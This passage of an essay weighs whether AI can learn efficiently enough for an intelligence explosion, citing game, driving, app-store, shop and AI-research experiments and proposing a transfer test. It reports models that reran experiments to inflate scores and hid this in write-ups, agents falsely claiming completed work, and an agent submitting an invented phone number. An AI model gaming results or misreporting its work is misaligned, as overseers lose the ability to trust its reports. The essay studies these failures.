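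This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can learn something unfamiliar from about as little practice as a person needs. It is a problem for anyone who, like Reed, uses a long board game to illustrate the need for practice. The human comparison rests on only 13 players who took part to the end. Epoch AI also calculates learning differently for people than for AI, which may make people look better than they are.

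A game is an easy place to learn, though, because it has a rulebook, it keeps score, and the player can start again after a mistake. The models also store what they learn in notes, which may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel once compared learning through notes to a saxophone teacher dismissing each student after one mistake and writing instructions for the next.

Results like these also depend on how testers handle a model's memory. On one of the ARC tests, which use unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers let it keep its private reasoning and summarised its older actions instead of deleting them, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Missing memory therefore explained much of the original low score, which would have looked like a failure to learn.

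### Self-driving cars

Driving is the standard example of a skill that AI learns slowly. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles, and Tesla's software has driven about 10 billion miles under customers' supervision. A teenager who practises for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 330,000 times as far. Patel thinks the gap is still at least a thousandfold if you count the teenager's previous sixteen years as training.

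The totals exaggerate how much experience the cars needed, because Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver before it had driven most of those miles. The computer in the car also limits what the software can learn. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the number of connections in the brain. By the Chinchilla formula, a model that small needs extra data to compensate.

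Some details favour Reed, however. Both companies already use simulators, and Waymo has trained its software on billions of simulated miles, yet they still had to do a lot of real driving. Byrnes adds that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Byrnes argues that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo did.

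The essay agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means nonstop driving, it is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times as long as the teenager's practice. So even someone who thinks the gap is mostly an illusion doesn't expect today's methods to learn to drive from as little practice as a teenager.

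Davidson can accept all of this because the forecast relies on methods that don't exist yet. Self-driving is good evidence that current methods learn slowly and that simulators have not replaced practice in the physical world, but it is much weaker evidence about what a better method could do.

### From digital practice to real work

Training a model on one task sometimes helps it with others. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) reports that training a model on the strategy game Diplomacy improved its scores on tests of customer support and industrial operations. Duffy runs a start-up that uses games to train AI and so has a reason to publish this kind of result. The scores also come from benchmarks rather than from customers.

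*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, explains why high benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance at work. Benchmarks need tasks that can be specified precisely and graded by a computer, and AI companies can train on exactly those tasks. Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is, for example when a CAPTCHA stops an agent that could otherwise have done the job.

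One alternative is to give AI the work that an organisation's own staff do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards Epoch AI applies to people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a smaller trial at Epoch in February, AI had failed every task. The tasks were different, so the two results don't give a rate of improvement, but they suggest that a lot of ability carries over to this kind of work and that a lot is still missing.

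Kapoor and colleagues went further and tested an agent in the real world. They run CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers with differing expectations about AI give agents long, messy tasks and study in detail what happens. In the first experiment, in spring 2026, the agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It had to write the code, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers.

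The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded with a breathing-exercise app. However, it lost track of the login details it had been given, so the researchers had to step in, and it gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for the real one. The finished app also had a sound switch that didn't work. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Setting up the agent had taken the researchers eight hours and cost about $50 more.

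In the experiment, the agent worked for 45 minutes and then waited ten days for Apple's approval. Even an infinitely fast agent would have finished less than an hour sooner. If the agent had needed five rounds of review to learn what Apple wanted, the process would have taken about seven weeks. It needed only one, probably because Apple's rules are public and the model had read a great deal about apps.

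The instructions are less clear when an AI runs a business. Kapoor and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The early version lost money through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, though journalists still talked it into giving its products away. The shop is closer to what Reed has in mind, because customers decide whether it succeeds. But the later version used newer models, so the improvement doesn't show that an AI shopkeeper learns from its own mistakes.

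Each of these experiments is a single case, and a second attempt could go differently. But they show that current AI can apply digital skills in some real settings without thousands of hours of practice there, at least when the work is mostly writing, coding and filling in forms.

### Whether AI can invent better ways to learn

Davidson's argument doesn't need today's AI to learn efficiently if AI can discover an efficient learning method. Owen and Bye (October 2026) tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked whether AI could make a discovery comparable to Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model trains itself using its earlier mistakes.

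Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper on SDPO, another training technique. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown, and for parts of the technique that broke the task's rules, reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

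Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

Newer models did better, but they probably had an unfair advantage from seeing the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper, it didn't fully solve the task. So these models had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing it.

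In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agent's papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent's initial ideas were often close to the authors' own, but it dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, it added caveats instead of trying something else. A rerun of one question with a different model and software had much the same problems.

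Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had done the work. Kapoor and Narayanan are also well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself, as they acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But other tests have had similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents attempted 15 open research problems. Even with lenient grading, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on only four. In 68 of the 135 submissions, the agent falsely claimed to have completed some piece of work.

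The results differ greatly when a computer can quickly score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. The agents could train a model and see the result in about half an hour, whereas the researchers had time for only a few such rounds.

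Companies report similar successes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI had Sol carry out Luna's final training from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. A far more efficient learning algorithm would presumably be one of those shifts.

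*An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a similar distinction between deep and shallow improvements. One of its examples is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people invented a new training procedure, Muon, that cut the time by 21%. In another contest, AI made a piece of code run over 15% faster than the best human version, but an expert described the AI's strategy as similar to what people were already doing, only "executed better".

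It isn't clear whether AI could find a better learning algorithm by optimizing an automatic score. A researcher could automatically count how many examples an algorithm needs to master an unfamiliar task, which would make the search resemble the one in which AI beat 28 people. But somebody has to choose the tasks, and Reed worries that AI would get better at those tasks without getting better at learning in general. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt says trial and error works worse for AI than for people because AI learns less from each attempt and is less reliable at telling whether it has done well. Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree. Owen and Bye's models were bad at judging their own results, and reran experiments to get a better score when nothing had improved.

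These failures are evidence against the view that AI could already automate the search for new learning methods. They are weaker evidence against Davidson's forecast, which begins only when AI matches people at research. The board game results went from no learning to nearly human learning in about five months, so we can't infer much about 2028 from a test in October 2026.

### Experiments on the explosion itself

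The researchers who estimated r to be below 1 after accounting for computing also proposed experiments to replace such estimates. They objected mainly that nobody can separate the causes of past progress from published papers and company budgets alone.

One experiment would measure how much of that progress came from better data. Researchers could train four models with equal computing power, one for each combination of old or new algorithms and old or new data. Suppose the model with old algorithms and old data scores 40 on a test, and the one with new algorithms and new data scores 80. If old algorithms with new data score 75, and new algorithms with old data score 45, then data accounts for most of the gain. That would favour Reed, because automated researchers can rewrite algorithms inside a data centre but can't always obtain better data there. If the 75 and 45 were swapped, the result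 would favour Davidson.

Patel already suspects that data is the main cause. Openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months, and Patel argues that competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, by querying a rival's model. This is some evidence for Patel's view, but tricks can also spread when researchers change jobs or publish papers.

Another proposal is to randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the computing made nearly as much progress, a shortage of chips would be less likely to stop an explosion. A third proposal is to check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, and even perfect answers about past methods might not apply to AI researchers working thousands of times faster.

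None of these experiments would show whether a method that learns well on digital tasks also learns well at work, which is what Davidson and Reed disagree about.

### A test of transfer

The earlier suggestion of ranking training methods on digital tasks and then on real jobs could become a proper experiment along these lines:

1. **Choose the learners.** Take one model and 20 ways of letting it learn from practice, such as keeping notes, retraining on its own attempts, or practising in a simulator that it builds. Using the same model throughout prevents a method from winning just because its model knew more to begin with.
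2. **Rank them on unfamiliar digital tasks.** These could include obscure games, invented programming languages and outdated office software. The score is how much each learner improves between its first and tenth attempts.
3. **Pick the jobs afterwards.** Once the ranking is final, an independent group chooses four office jobs, such as handling insurance claims. Each learner gets 100 hours of recordings and a month of supervised practice, and so do some new employees. Managers grade the work without knowing who did it.
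4. **Include a market.** Each learner also runs one of 20 similar vending machines for several months, and its score is how much its profits improve.

The main result is the rank correlation between the digital tasks and the jobs, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relationship. Davidson should predict at least 0.7, and Reed should predict less than 0.3. With 20 learners and no real relationship, a correlation above 0.45 or below −0.45 would occur only about one time in 20, so a result of 0.7 would be hard to attribute to chance. A result of 0.5 would give either side little reason to change its view.

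| Result | Who should predict it | What should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The digital ranking holds for the office jobs and the vending machines. | Davidson | Reed should accept that developers can recognise a good learner without leaving the data centre much. |
| It holds for the office jobs but not the vending machines. | Neither | Reed should concede most office work, and Davidson should expect AI to need practice in real markets before it can run companies. |
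| It holds for neither. | Reed | Davidson should add the time it takes to test each new method in real businesses. |

The comparison with new employees would instead measure how far today's best learners are from human efficiency. A large gap wouldn't refute Davidson, who expects efficient learning only by the end of an explosion.

Computing for the 80 office trials would cost about $240,000 at the $3,000 per project that Kirgis and colleagues allowed. Managers' time and the vending machines would add to this, but an AI company could easily afford the total. Before the trials, both sides should publish their predictions, as members of the CRUX team did before their research experiments. They should also state how each result would change their forecast for most jobs.

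Reed could still object that methods far better than today's might behave differently. Repeating the test every year would help check this. If Reed is right about Goodhart's law, the correlation should fall as developers put more effort into the digital tasks, because more of the top-ranked methods would be good only at the tests.
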